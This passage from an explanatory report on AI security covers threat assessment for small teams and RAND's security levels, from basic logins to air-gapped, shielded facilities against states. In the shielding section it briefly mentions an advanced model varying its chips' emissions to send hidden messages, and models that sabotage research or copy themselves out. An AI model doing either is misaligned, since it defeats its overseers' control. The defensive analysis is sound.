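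That estimate leaves out an adversary who would read the messages secretly, such as an intelligence service, which would have no reason to publish what it found. Another commenter pointed out that a large share of AI researchers use the site and that their drafts and messages could be valuable. The post mostly deals with large-scale criminal attacks, and the administrator is probably right about those, but the critics have a stronger case about states.

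Telling users what the site can't protect was still a good decision. It takes almost no effort and should reduce the amount of sensitive material that people store there. It doesn't protect messages that users sent years ago, and the administrator estimates that building reliable deletion would take many months of engineering work. Potential attackers could also learn from the post that the defences were modest, but they could have guessed that from the site's public code.

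### A worked example with twelve people

This example uses an imaginary company and illustrative figures. The company's twelve people adapt public language models to check computer chip designs. They have paid access to several AI models, an unpublished training method, and customers' confidential designs.

The team estimates a 20% chance each year that criminals will break in and cause a loss of $200,000. Basic measures, such as better account protection and prompt software updates, would cut that chance to 5%. The team also estimates a 1% chance each year that a state will target it, mainly to get its customers' designs. The state would have a 90% chance of succeeding, or 85% with the basic measures, and a successful attack would cause a loss of $20 million.

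The company could store less data worth stealing instead of trying to keep a state out, for example by returning customers' designs at the end of each job and deleting its own copies. The team assumes this would halve the loss from a theft by a state.

| Change | Expected yearly loss before | Expected yearly loss after | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measures against criminals | 20% × $200,000 = $40,000 | 5% × $200,000 = $10,000 | $30,000 |
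| Basic measures against a state | 1% × 90% × $20 million = $180,000 | 1% × 85% × $20 million = $170,000 | $10,000 |
| Halving what a state could take | 1% × 90% × $20 million = $180,000 | 1% × 90% × $10 million = $90,000 | $90,000 |

The basic measures save $40,000 in all, three-quarters of it by reducing losses to criminals, so the company can justify them even if it doubts that any spy is interested. They reduce the expected loss from state attacks by less than 6%, because state attackers still succeed 85% of the time. Holding less that is worth stealing works much better against the state, because it reduces the loss even when an attack succeeds.

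Making both changes reduces the expected loss to a state from $180,000 to $85,000. This saves $95,000 rather than the $100,000 obtained by adding the separate savings, because they overlap slightly. Holding less could save more than the table shows if it also made the company a less attractive target. If returning the designs also halved the chance of selection, the expected loss would fall from $180,000 to $45,000.

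These are savings before costs. If the basic measures cost $15,000 a year in fees and staff time, the company comes out $25,000 ahead. Returning old designs is well worth doing if it takes a few hours a month, but not if the company needs those designs to improve its product and would lose $150,000 of business without them.

### What the result depends on

The team should change one input at a time to see whether its decision survives.

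| Input changed | Basic measures save | Halving what is held saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Chance that a state chooses the company: 0.1% | $31,000 | $9,000 |
| Chance that a state chooses the company: 5% | $80,000 | $450,000 |
| Loss to a state: $2 million | $31,000 | $9,000 |
| Criminal risk falls from 3% to 0.75% | $14,500 | $90,000 |
| Loss to criminals: $20,000 | $13,000 | $90,000 |
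| Basic measures cut a state's success to 60% | $90,000 | $90,000 |

The value of holding less depends most on the chance of selection, which is also the number the team knows least about. Holding less saves more than the basic measures only if that chance is above about 0.38% a year, and nobody can reliably tell 0.1% from 1% for a particular start-up. The team can still act on a range. If returning old designs costs $5,000 a year, it is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.06%, so the team can go ahead without a more precise estimate. A step that costs $80,000 makes sense only if the chance is near or above the 1% estimate, so it can wait for better evidence.

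The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 24% of small businesses had been victims of cyber crime in the previous year, as had 22% of businesses in the information and communication sector. Both figures are close to the 20% for criminals in the example. But most of those crimes involved phishing (deceptive messages), and only 3% of all businesses experienced any other kind of cyber crime.

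The survey suggests that the example's $200,000 loss is far above a typical one. The median cost of a non-phishing cyber crime was £250, and nine in ten victims put theirs at £5,000 or less. But DSIT and the Home Office warn that their survey misses attacks nobody noticed and can't measure rare, very expensive ones well. Most of the businesses surveyed also have no AI credits to steal. METR's $600,000 theft was three times the loss in the example. A company that sets spending limits on its accounts could reasonably assume a much lower loss than one that doesn't.

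Expected loss can also understate what the company should spend. A $20 million loss would probably destroy a firm of twelve, and its owners may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. But a firm worth $5 million can lose only $5 million of its own, and its customers would bear the other $15 million. Halving what the firm holds would cut the total loss to $10 million, which would still wipe it out, so the firm would save nothing if it counted only its own losses. A company that ignores its customers' losses will spend too little, which is one reason for customers to write security requirements into their contracts.

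### Self-importance and complacency

Small teams can overestimate their importance because they spend their days on one idea and it is flattering to think a foreign government would steal it. The dispute over secrecy at MIRI, a small AI research institute, was partly about whether its work was important enough to hide. A team that wrongly thinks it is a state's target may turn down collaborators, delay publications and hire a full-time security officer, who would make up a twelfth of the staff in the example. It may also buy protection against listening devices before protecting its email accounts.

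The team can ask a friendly outside expert to name five organisations that hold something similar and rank them by how attractive they would be to a thief. If the expert finds five better targets within ten minutes, the team should lower its estimate of the threat.

Teams often become complacent because they know of no attack on them, but METR could have said the same for most of the three weeks in which a thief was using its key. Other teams judge the threat by what they held two years ago and overlook what they have accumulated since. Partners are easy to forget too. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 22% of small businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, so a start-up shouldn't assume that a small customer will point out its weaknesses.

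Too much protection slows the team every day, and the team may never find out that it was unnecessary. Too little usually does no harm until information is stolen, but the theft can't be undone. For most small teams, a sensible starting assumption is that criminals will attack and states will not. A team has reason to drop that assumption only if it can name something it has that a state couldn't easily get elsewhere, or a partner whose assets the team can reach. Evaluators and contractors with access to unreleased models will often meet that condition, but a start-up that builds an ordinary product on a public model seldom will.

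### Events that call for a new assessment

NPSA and NCSC recommend reviewing security as the team grows, moves to new premises, takes on more partners or looks for investment. An AI team should add events that change its value to a thief or its visibility:

- a breakthrough, such as a method that would save a rival several months
- access to a partner's unreleased model or confidential data
- a large contract, particularly with a government or a well-known AI developer
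- press attention, or a product launch that attracts many users
- talks with an investor who wants technical details
- the departure of someone who could explain an important method from memory
- expansion into a country whose laws could force the company to share data
- a break-in, a near-miss or a warning, including one at a similar organisation
- the release of an AI model that is much better at finding software flaws

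Some funders leave less to the team's judgement. ARIA, a British government research funder, requires the companies it supports to take reasonable account of the Secure Innovation guidance, starting by making a board member responsible for security and listing their critical assets.

The team can see many of these events coming. A contract takes weeks to negotiate and a press release has a date, so the team should assess the threat before it signs or announces anything, while it can still decide to receive less data or say less in public. After a breakthrough, the best time is before the discoverers describe it to the whole company.

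Some events lower the risk, such as a rival publishing the same method, a contract ending or the team deleting a partner's data. The team can then remove restrictions that no longer protect anything. Small changes may not trigger a review by themselves, so the team should also schedule regular reviews, perhaps every six months. Much of the first assessment will still be accurate at the second review, which should take a morning.

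## Protecting against criminals, opportunists and insiders

Each of RAND's security levels includes everything in the level below and costs much more. RAND therefore advises organisations to get one level working well before paying for the next, unless they will soon need measures that take years to set up. A project can reach SL1 largely by switching on features of products it already uses. SL2 mostly means applying good practice thoroughly on every account and machine. SL3 is a bigger change because it also restricts people the organisation trusts.

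### Logins, updates and devices

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. At SL1 this can be a code from a text message or an app, which stops an attacker who has only bought or guessed the password. But a caller posing as the IT department can talk an employee into reading out the code. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) reports that in simulated attacks, calls and texts had a median success rate 40% higher than emails.

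SL2 therefore requires hardware security keys for sensitive systems. These devices respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful from them. Using them takes most staff a few seconds a day. Engineers who work with the weights will be interrupted more often, because RAND suggests asking for the key again after about a minute.

RAND shortens the deadline for installing software updates at each level:

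| Level | Staff devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month if updating is difficult |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
| SL3 (critical fixes) | 2 days | 7 days |

Many organisations miss even the slowest of these. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully fix a known flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Software flaws overtook stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual study. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. The data ends in October 2025, before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so slow updates are probably more dangerous now.

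Fast updates have drawbacks too. An update sometimes breaks other software, and two days leave little time to test it. A team may also have to interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks.

At SL2, the organisation encrypts every laptop and installs management software that can enforce settings and erase a lost machine. These measures help keep a thief from reading the research notes on a stolen laptop. RAND wants staff to be able to report a loss without blame, since someone who expects a reprimand may spend the weekend looking for the laptop before reporting it. Management software also gives the employer some control over the device, so employees may reasonably refuse to have it on their own phones.

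### Access to the weights, and what happens when people leave

The SL2 rule that weights stay on servers gives the security team fewer places to watch. A frontier model wouldn't fit on most laptops, but a model with 7 billion parameters takes up only about 14 gigabytes, so a small company with such a model has to enforce the rule. Its engineers can then no longer test the model offline. The company also has to search its network for stray copies, because an attacker needs to steal only one.

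Role-based access ties permissions to jobs, so a new data engineer gets the permissions that data engineers need and loses them after moving to another team. An attacker who steals one account can then reach only part of the company's files. But staff sometimes have to wait for access, and someone has to keep the roles up to date. To protect research insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add an informal rule at SL2 that teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.

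When someone leaves, the organisation should close their accounts that day, collect their devices and confirm that they have deleted any company files from personal accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary, so a manager can use the exit interview to name the two or three methods that remain confidential. This is more useful, and fairer to the person leaving, than a vague warning about everything they learned in the job.

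### Why the experts expected friction at SL3

The experts in both RAND studies largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 measures. These are standard practice, many organisations already have them, and they are useful whoever the attacker is.

Because SL3 also covers insiders, its measures have to slow down authorised people, most of whom are honest. In the 2024 study, some experts wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

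Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the disruption. Supporters of disruptive measures seldom denied the disruption, and critics seldom denied the security need. Defence contractors already work under constraints like those of SL3, so companies can function with them, but the experts' views on how much they would slow an AI laboratory are informed guesses.

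| SL3 measure | What it makes harder | Cost in daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity labels on documents | Sharing a valuable method by mistake | Authors have to classify what they write |
| Network segmentation (dividing the network into zones) | Moving from an office laptop to the training servers | Extra logins, and requests to connect systems |
| No personal devices for research | Getting in through a badly protected home computer | Staff carry a second laptop or phone |
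| Checks on outside software | Supply-chain attacks | Engineers wait for approval of new components |
| Screening of new staff | Hiring someone under a false identity | Slower hiring and intrusive questions |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Copying files in bulk | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Narrow interfaces to the weights | Copying the model | Some research tools stop working |

The ban on personal devices is a response to past attacks. RAND describes a breach at the password-manager company LastPass that began on an employee's personal computer. The attacker used a flaw in a media program that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

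The checks on outside software also guard against attacks like the one in December 2022, when attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, with a malicious one that collected sensitive data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend keeping each component at a version that somebody has reviewed, and opening unfamiliar code only on a separate system. The first recommendation conflicts with the two-day deadline for updates, because a team that installs every release immediately may install a malicious one. One compromise is to install security fixes quickly and wait a week or two before installing other releases, so that other users have time to discover problems.

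### Using the weights without being able to copy them

At SL3, even authorised staff can't read the weights file directly. RAND offers three ways for them to work with the model. They can use a few reviewed functions, such as sending in text and receiving an answer. They can run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out. Or they can work freely in an isolated room, with no network connection and checks on devices that enter or leave.

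The second option depends on how long a thief would need to extract the model. A server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Suppose a model occupies one terabyte at 16 bits per weight. A thief could settle for a less precise 4-bit copy of 250 gigabytes, which would take about 71 years to extract at that rate.

Another of RAND's examples is much less safe. It allows each researcher one gigabyte of output a month and caps accounts at 50. A thief who controlled one account would need about 21 years to extract the 4-bit copy, but one who controlled all 50 would need only five months. The limit on total output therefore matters more than the limit per person.

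Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) need full access to the weights, so they don't fit any of the three options. A laboratory that adopts narrow interfaces may have to rebuild those tools or move some of its safety research into the isolated room.

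### Insider-threat programmes

An insider-threat programme combines screening, training, monitoring and rules that stop one person from acting alone. At SL3, RAND suggests background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. This rule makes tampering harder without requiring anyone to suspect a colleague, but it delays urgent repairs when no second approver is available.

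Colleagues often notice problems before software does. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, since nobody counts the odd behaviour of people who stole nothing. A better example is the attempt to bribe a Tesla employee to install malicious software, which NPSA and NCSC say failed because the employee reported it. Staff are more likely to report such attempts if they trust their employer to treat them well afterwards.

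Monitoring software learns what each person normally does and raises an alert when they do something different, such as downloading a thousand files at night. It might have caught Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's files, but he spread his uploads over almost a year, and such software may come to treat slow, steady copying as normal.

### The costs to the people being watched

Even accurate monitoring mostly flags innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose a laboratory has 200 employees and its software wrongly flags 1% of them each month. That makes 24 false alarms a year. If the laboratory has one thief every five years, its investigators will look into about 120 honest people for each thief, even if the software catches every thief.

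The warning signs are also ambiguous. NPSA and NCSC mention conflicts at work, changed working patterns and declining performance, all of which can result from illness, a new baby or a bad manager. They recommend a supportive response, which is sensible because most people who show these signs will need help rather than an investigation. Their list of possible checks on new staff includes financial records. Debt can make a bribe more tempting, but many people have debts, and rejecting all of these applicants would mostly exclude people from poorer families.

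Biased monitoring can also produce misleading evidence. If investigators watch employees from one country more closely, they will find more rule-breaking among them even if everyone breaks the rules equally often. They may then take this as a reason to watch those employees even more closely.

An organisation can reduce these harms by monitoring its assets more than its people. Recording every access to the weights is much less intrusive than reading everyone's messages, and it detects much of what matters. Other safeguards include telling staff what the software records, applying the same rules to executives, deleting old records, and having someone outside an employee's team review an alert before anyone questions the employee. Laws on workplace monitoring differ between countries, so the organisation should get legal advice before it starts.

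Monitoring can also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at SL2, but it means little if managers can look up which employees contacted whom to complain about them. The records are also valuable to a spy, since they may show which employees are unhappy or short of money, so an employer that collects more than it needs has more to protect.

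### What a cloud provider can take over

A small team can hand most physical security to a cloud provider. RAND says that storing weights with a standard provider meets the SL2 requirement for guarded data centres. The provider also maintains the hardware and supplies tools for encryption, logins and record-keeping. RAND thinks small and medium-sized organisations should generally rely on such tools, because an inexperienced team that builds its own is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

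The team still decides who has access, which files are public and what software runs on the rented machines. A provider usually can't tell whether the team meant to make a folder public. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, so expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes. They can also last for months. Verizon studied the cloud accounts of companies that other organisations depend on. Help Net Security reports that only 23% of these companies completely fixed their gaps in multifactor authentication, and that half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took nearly eight months to fix.

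Using a provider adds risks, because its staff may be able to access customers' data and a government may be able to demand it. If a team adapts a model through the provider's training service, the provider may also hold the adapted weights and the training examples. The contract should specify who can see them, when the provider deletes them, and whether it may train its own models on them.

Ordinary cloud hosting is no longer enough at SL3. RAND recommends keeping the weights on machines that the organisation doesn't share with other customers, in a part of the cloud reserved for sensitive data. For most start-ups below that level, a well-configured cloud account is safer than a server in the office.

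### A plan for the twelve-person firm

The imaginary firm from the threat assessment adapts public models to check chip designs. It had estimated that basic measures would cost $15,000 a year and save $40,000. At illustrative prices, the measures cost $14,850: $720 for two security keys for everyone, $2,880 for a year of management and protection software, and $11,250 for 150 hours of staff time at $75 an hour. Whoever runs security works about 100 of those hours, and everyone else spends the rest on logins and updates.

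The official British quick-start guide for founders begins with appointing a security lead, according to *New guidance to drive secure innovation in the UK*. In this firm, the lead could be a founder or senior engineer who spends about two days a week on security for the first four weeks and an hour or less a week after that.

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Name the lead; put security keys on email, cloud and code accounts; set spending limits on AI services |
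| 2 | Encrypt and register every laptop; turn on automatic updates and remote erasure |
| 3 | Move adapted weights and customers' designs to servers; grant access by role; close unused accounts |
| 4 | Return or delete old designs; make backups and restore one as a test; write a leaver's checklist and a one-page incident plan |

The firm should secure email first because someone who controls an employee's email can usually reset that employee's other passwords. The incident plan should list who makes decisions and whom to call, including the cloud provider and the insurer. The firm should keep a printed copy, since it may need the plan when its computers don't work.

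During the rest of the first year, the firm can meet the remaining requirements of SL2. It should review its suppliers, run a practice phishing attack by phone and email, and pay an outside company to test its defences. SL2 also requires qualified people on call day and night. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take more than four employees working 40 hours each, a third of the firm, so it should buy this service from a specialist, which will add to the $15,000.

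The firm can adopt some inexpensive SL3 measures early, such as pinning software versions, keeping customers' designs off personal devices and checking references. It can leave out behavioural monitoring. Twelve people would give the software little normal behaviour to learn from, and the founders would probably find its alerts harder to interpret than a conversation with an employee.

The firm doesn't yet need a full-time security lead. Once it has taken the basic measures and returned old designs, its expected yearly loss is $95,000, with $10,000 from criminals and $85,000 from states. A lead would plausibly cost $200,000 a year, which is more than the firm would save even if the lead removed all of that risk. A lead who could halve the remaining loss would pay for themselves once that loss reached $400,000 a year, about four times the present figure.

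The firm might need a full-time security lead once it takes on several large customers or gains access to a partner's unreleased model. A contract that required SL3 would also justify the post, because someone has to run the insider programme and review sensitive changes. By then, someone other than the engineer who built the systems also needs to check them. Headcount is a weaker guide, since a 60-person company with nothing unusual to steal may need a full-time lead less than a 15-person evaluator does.

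### How the work fails

Security programmes often fail after the organisation has bought the right products and written sensible rules. The lead can look for the common failures with simple tests:

| Failure | How to spot it |
|---|---|
| Exceptions for founders | List every exception with a reason and an end date, and check the founders' accounts first |
| Logs that nobody reads | Arrange a harmless suspicious login and time how long it takes for someone to respond |
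| Stale accounts | Compare active accounts with the payroll and the list of contractors every month |
| Tools bought but not configured | Count the machines that report to each tool and compare the number with the inventory |

Founders ask for exceptions to security rules because they travel often and dislike delays, but their accounts usually have the widest access. Other employees soon notice and ask for exceptions too. If a rule is unworkable for a founder, it may be a bad rule for everyone, and the lead should change it openly.

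Contractors' accounts and shared passwords are easy to miss because they don't belong to anyone on the payroll. Programs also have accounts, and their access keys can keep working for years after the project ends. Each of these needs a named owner, and the lead should disable any that nobody claims.

Where possible, software should enforce rules so that people don't have to remember them. RAND gives the example of millions of emails meant for US military addresses, which end in ".mil", that went to Mali's ".ml" domain because senders left out the "i". A filter could have stopped many of these emails, far more than a reminder to type carefully would have.

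Staff also get around rules that make their work too difficult. Help Net Security reports that using unapproved AI tools has become the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data on leaks, after its share rose fourfold in a year. An engineer who pastes a customer's chip design into a personal chatbot account is usually just trying to finish a task. The firm can block the best-known services, but it will probably prevent more leaks by paying for an approved tool that works just as well.

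## Protecting against state intelligence services

A developer at SL3 can still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, which may know of software flaws that no update fixes and can keep trying for years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a top-priority operation could involve hackers probing the network while recruiters approach staff of every rank. Other agents could tamper with hardware before it reaches the developer, and specialists could study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. If all of that fails, the attackers may try a physical break-in.

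SL4 and SL5 add measures against each of these abilities. The table combines RAND's benchmarks for weights with those for insights.

| What a state can do | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use many zero-days | Isolated storage for weights | No outside connection, except for models that customers are using |
| Take full control of a computer's software | Security limits built into hardware | Mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed |
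| Pick up emissions, sounds and images of screens | Shielded and soundproofed rooms | The strictest standards for secure buildings |
| Plant, bribe or threaten staff | Two-person access and closer monitoring | Government clearance or an equivalent check |
| Approach staff at home or abroad | Travel rules, and remote work only from approved places | Tighter travel limits, no remote work, possibly on-site housing |
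| Tamper with suppliers' products | Independent checks on hardware | Separate suppliers for separate teams |

The rules on travel, remote work and housing come from the benchmarks for insights. A spy who befriends a researcher on holiday may learn an idea, but can't get a five-terabyte file that way.

### Isolated networks

Since updates can't stop zero-days, RAND wants developers to reduce what an attacker can reach until little enough remains for the security team to inspect by hand. At SL4, the developer isolates the machines that store the weights. At SL5, all weights except those serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection (an air gap). Nobody may plug an outside device into that network, even to fix a critical failure.

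RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But an attacker with an 80% chance of getting through each layer still has a 17% chance of getting through all eight. The layers also have to be independent, because eight products that one administrator can switch off give little more protection than one.

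States have breached air gaps before. The American-Israeli Stuxnet attack reached isolated computers in Iran's nuclear programme, and RAND cites reports that a Dutch mole helped and that the malicious software came in through hacked suppliers. An air gap forces the attacker to get a person or a device inside, so its protection depends on how well the developer controls staff and equipment.

### Relying on hardware instead of software

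An intruder who controls a computer's operating system can change any rule the operating system enforces. From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. For example, if a program limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, an attacker who can edit the program can remove the limit. A separate device that physically cannot send data any faster still enforces the limit, even if the attacker controls every computer behind it.

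Weights are also exposed while a model is running, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks.

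Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block access even from the server they are installed in, and that run only code the developer has approved and signed. They warn that approving each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker may be able to combine several harmless operations to copy the weights.

### Shielded rooms

A state may be able to reconstruct information from a computer's radio emissions or power use, or listen to a conversation through a window. Thiergart and colleagues base their secure rooms on SCIFs, the sealed facilities where American officials handle highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier against sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety rules require them, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. People enter through two interlocking doors, which prevent anyone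 from slipping in behind an authorised person.

Inside these rooms, the racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, cutting their power by a factor of ten billion. One reason is that an advanced AI model might vary its own chips' emissions to send a hidden message. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider, although this version of their standard has no measures designed only for such models.

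Brass-Gershovich and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding is necessary, and the experts they consulted were split over whether such measures are worth the cost. A project with a limited budget could reasonably begin by banning wireless devices and covering windows while it finds out how much shielding its site needs.

### Vetted staff, travel limits and on-site housing

Intelligence services can pressure people as well as pay them. RAND cites a report that Russia forced Ukrainians to spy by threatening to kill their families. A background check can't rule this out, since a loyal employee may come under pressure years after being hired. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore includes personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

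Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that, for insights at SL4, no one should be able to open the most sensitive material alone. Staff would report certain relationships and be screened when they leave secure areas. They would also have to take holidays, because someone else doing their job may notice irregularities. The security team could plant "canary traps", which are pieces of false information that reveal the source of a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

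Compartmentalisation limits what a spy can take if all these checks fail. At SL4, each compartment has its own encryption, so a planted employee can reach only one group of insights. At SL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This severely restricts AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Travel limits keep staff away from places where a hostile service can legally search their devices or approach them with little risk. At SL4, people may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At SL5, they can't work on insights remotely, because nobody can guard and shield every employee's home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include on-site living quarters in the SL5 benchmark, which would reduce the time staff spend where a foreign agent could watch or approach them.

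How many people would have to live under these restrictions depends on the asset being protected. RAND's Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 wouldn't require a whole organisation to work in a secure facility, because most work in AI laboratories doesn't need direct access to a frontier model's full weights. This argument is good for weights but weaker for insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to require broader restrictions on daily work.

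Vetting has limits too. A standard US government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and that investigators might not be able to complete checks on many of the people a project would want to hire. Rejecting all of them might keep out a few spies, but the project would also lose a large share of the best candidates, and a foreign service could still recruit an American.

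### Separate supply chains

A state that can't get into a developer's building may be able to tamper with the products the developer buys. A backdoor added to a chip during manufacturing can bypass every later protection. At SL4 for insights, the developer has independent experts verify its hardware supply chain. It also uses reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. Several people can then build the program separately and compare their copies, and any difference may reveal tampering.

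At SL5, the developer buys equipment for different compartments through separate channels, so a state that has corrupted one supplier doesn't get into all of them. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar idea to the links between buildings by requiring data to pass through two encryption devices from different makers. If each device has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both do is 1%.

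Few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a developer may have no second supplier. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible, and otherwise stricter testing, including X-ray inspection of critical parts. Those tests may catch crude changes, but a very small alteration deep inside a chip is much harder to find.

### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a developer should then be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. The group worries that a state could steal a model capable of automating AI research and use it to build even better models. It thinks SL5 will probably arrive too late to prevent this unless developers speed up.

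Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's draft standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adds instructions to existing controls. For example, the NIST catalogue has a control that requires two people to approve certain actions, but leaves each organisation to decide which ones. The overlay directs developers to operations on their most sensitive models, and requires one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance. The online edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families. A complete standard would need many more, because this version covers only work that takes years to prepare:

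- **Buildings.** Builders have to include shielding, alarms and sealed walls from the start, since these are hard to add later.
- **Chips.** Security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before manufacturing begins, so developers need to tell chip makers early what they want.
- **Staff.** A developer needs people to run background checks, interview references and monitor access. It has to assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels and screen staff again every 13 to 18 months.
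- **Suppliers.** Security requirements have to be in the contracts with suppliers and with the suppliers' own subcontractors.

The network also needs a new design. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Researchers can't write and test code interactively inside an enclave. They have to prepare it elsewhere, and it must pass testing before it can run with access to the weights.

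The speed limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it. Suppose the models in an enclave send out 1 billion tokens a day, or about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per token. A thief who used all of that capacity would need nearly three and a half years to steal a five-terabyte model. At 100 billion tokens a day, the theft would take less than two weeks.

A laboratory where AI does most of the research, the standard's main use case, could produce a great deal of text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, summarising results inside, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. They acknowledge that training one model at several sites is a harder problem and might be infeasible, because staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

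### Where a developer may need the government

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5. They model their background form on the one for US security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. They also haven't worked out how to screen foreign staff to the same standard, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees.

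Government help could also improve equipment. Companies normally have to use commercial encryption devices, while the government and its contractors can get devices that meet a higher NSA standard. The government also runs a programme of trusted chip factories, which private companies can use only for work on a government contract.

Another open question is who should certify the buildings. The draft leaves this to the developer's own security chief or site manager, who may be under pressure to approve a building that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government inspector would be more independent of the company but would still answer to the government.

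The standard requires developers to screen all outside data for material that could poison or manipulate a model. Even an air-gapped model would be compromised if it were trained on poisoned data. No government can simply supply the technology to meet this requirement, and Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They recommend holding new data in a separate area until software has checked it, having people review anything suspicious, and funding research into better methods.

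Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, as did a former NSA cybersecurity director, so it draws on experience of both AI laboratories and state attacks. According to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. The standard is also a first draft, and expert agreement on its design doesn't prove that it would withstand a real operation.

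### Whether anything can keep out the most capable states

RAND's most optimistic experts thought SL3 was enough to stop any adversary, while the most pessimistic doubted that anything could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Who is right depends partly on whether the system is connected to the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't protect a connected system from a determined and capable state.

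Nevo explained the difficulty to AI Frontiers by comparing models with encryption keys. Decades of experience have shown that a device can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody has comparable evidence for a model that answers questions from the public. Researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. The pessimists therefore have a strong case about models sold to the public, but a weaker one about a model on an isolated network that only a few people can use.

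RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. This gives some support to pessimism about keeping out state intelligence services. But failures are more likely to become public than successes, so known breaches can't show how often good security works.

Quantitative trading firms, which use secret mathematical methods to trade, show that companies can protect compact ideas from rivals. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that several people told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. This is much weaker evidence that companies can protect such ideas from states, since no intelligence service is known to have made a trading firm its top priority.

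People also mean different things by "secure". If a defence raises a state's cost of theft from $10 million to $1 billion, it has hindered the attacker considerably, even if the theft succeeds. Someone who counts only complete prevention as success would call it a failure.

Estimates of how long SL5 would take also vary. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, three to four years after its founding. Both are guesses about technology that developers have yet to build, and delays in chip design or construction could easily add a year or more.

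Realistic testing could narrow the dispute. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords. Developers would learn what to fix from any attack that succeeded. Failed attacks would be encouraging, but a foreign service may have more time or know a method that the testers don't.

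### The case for a national effort

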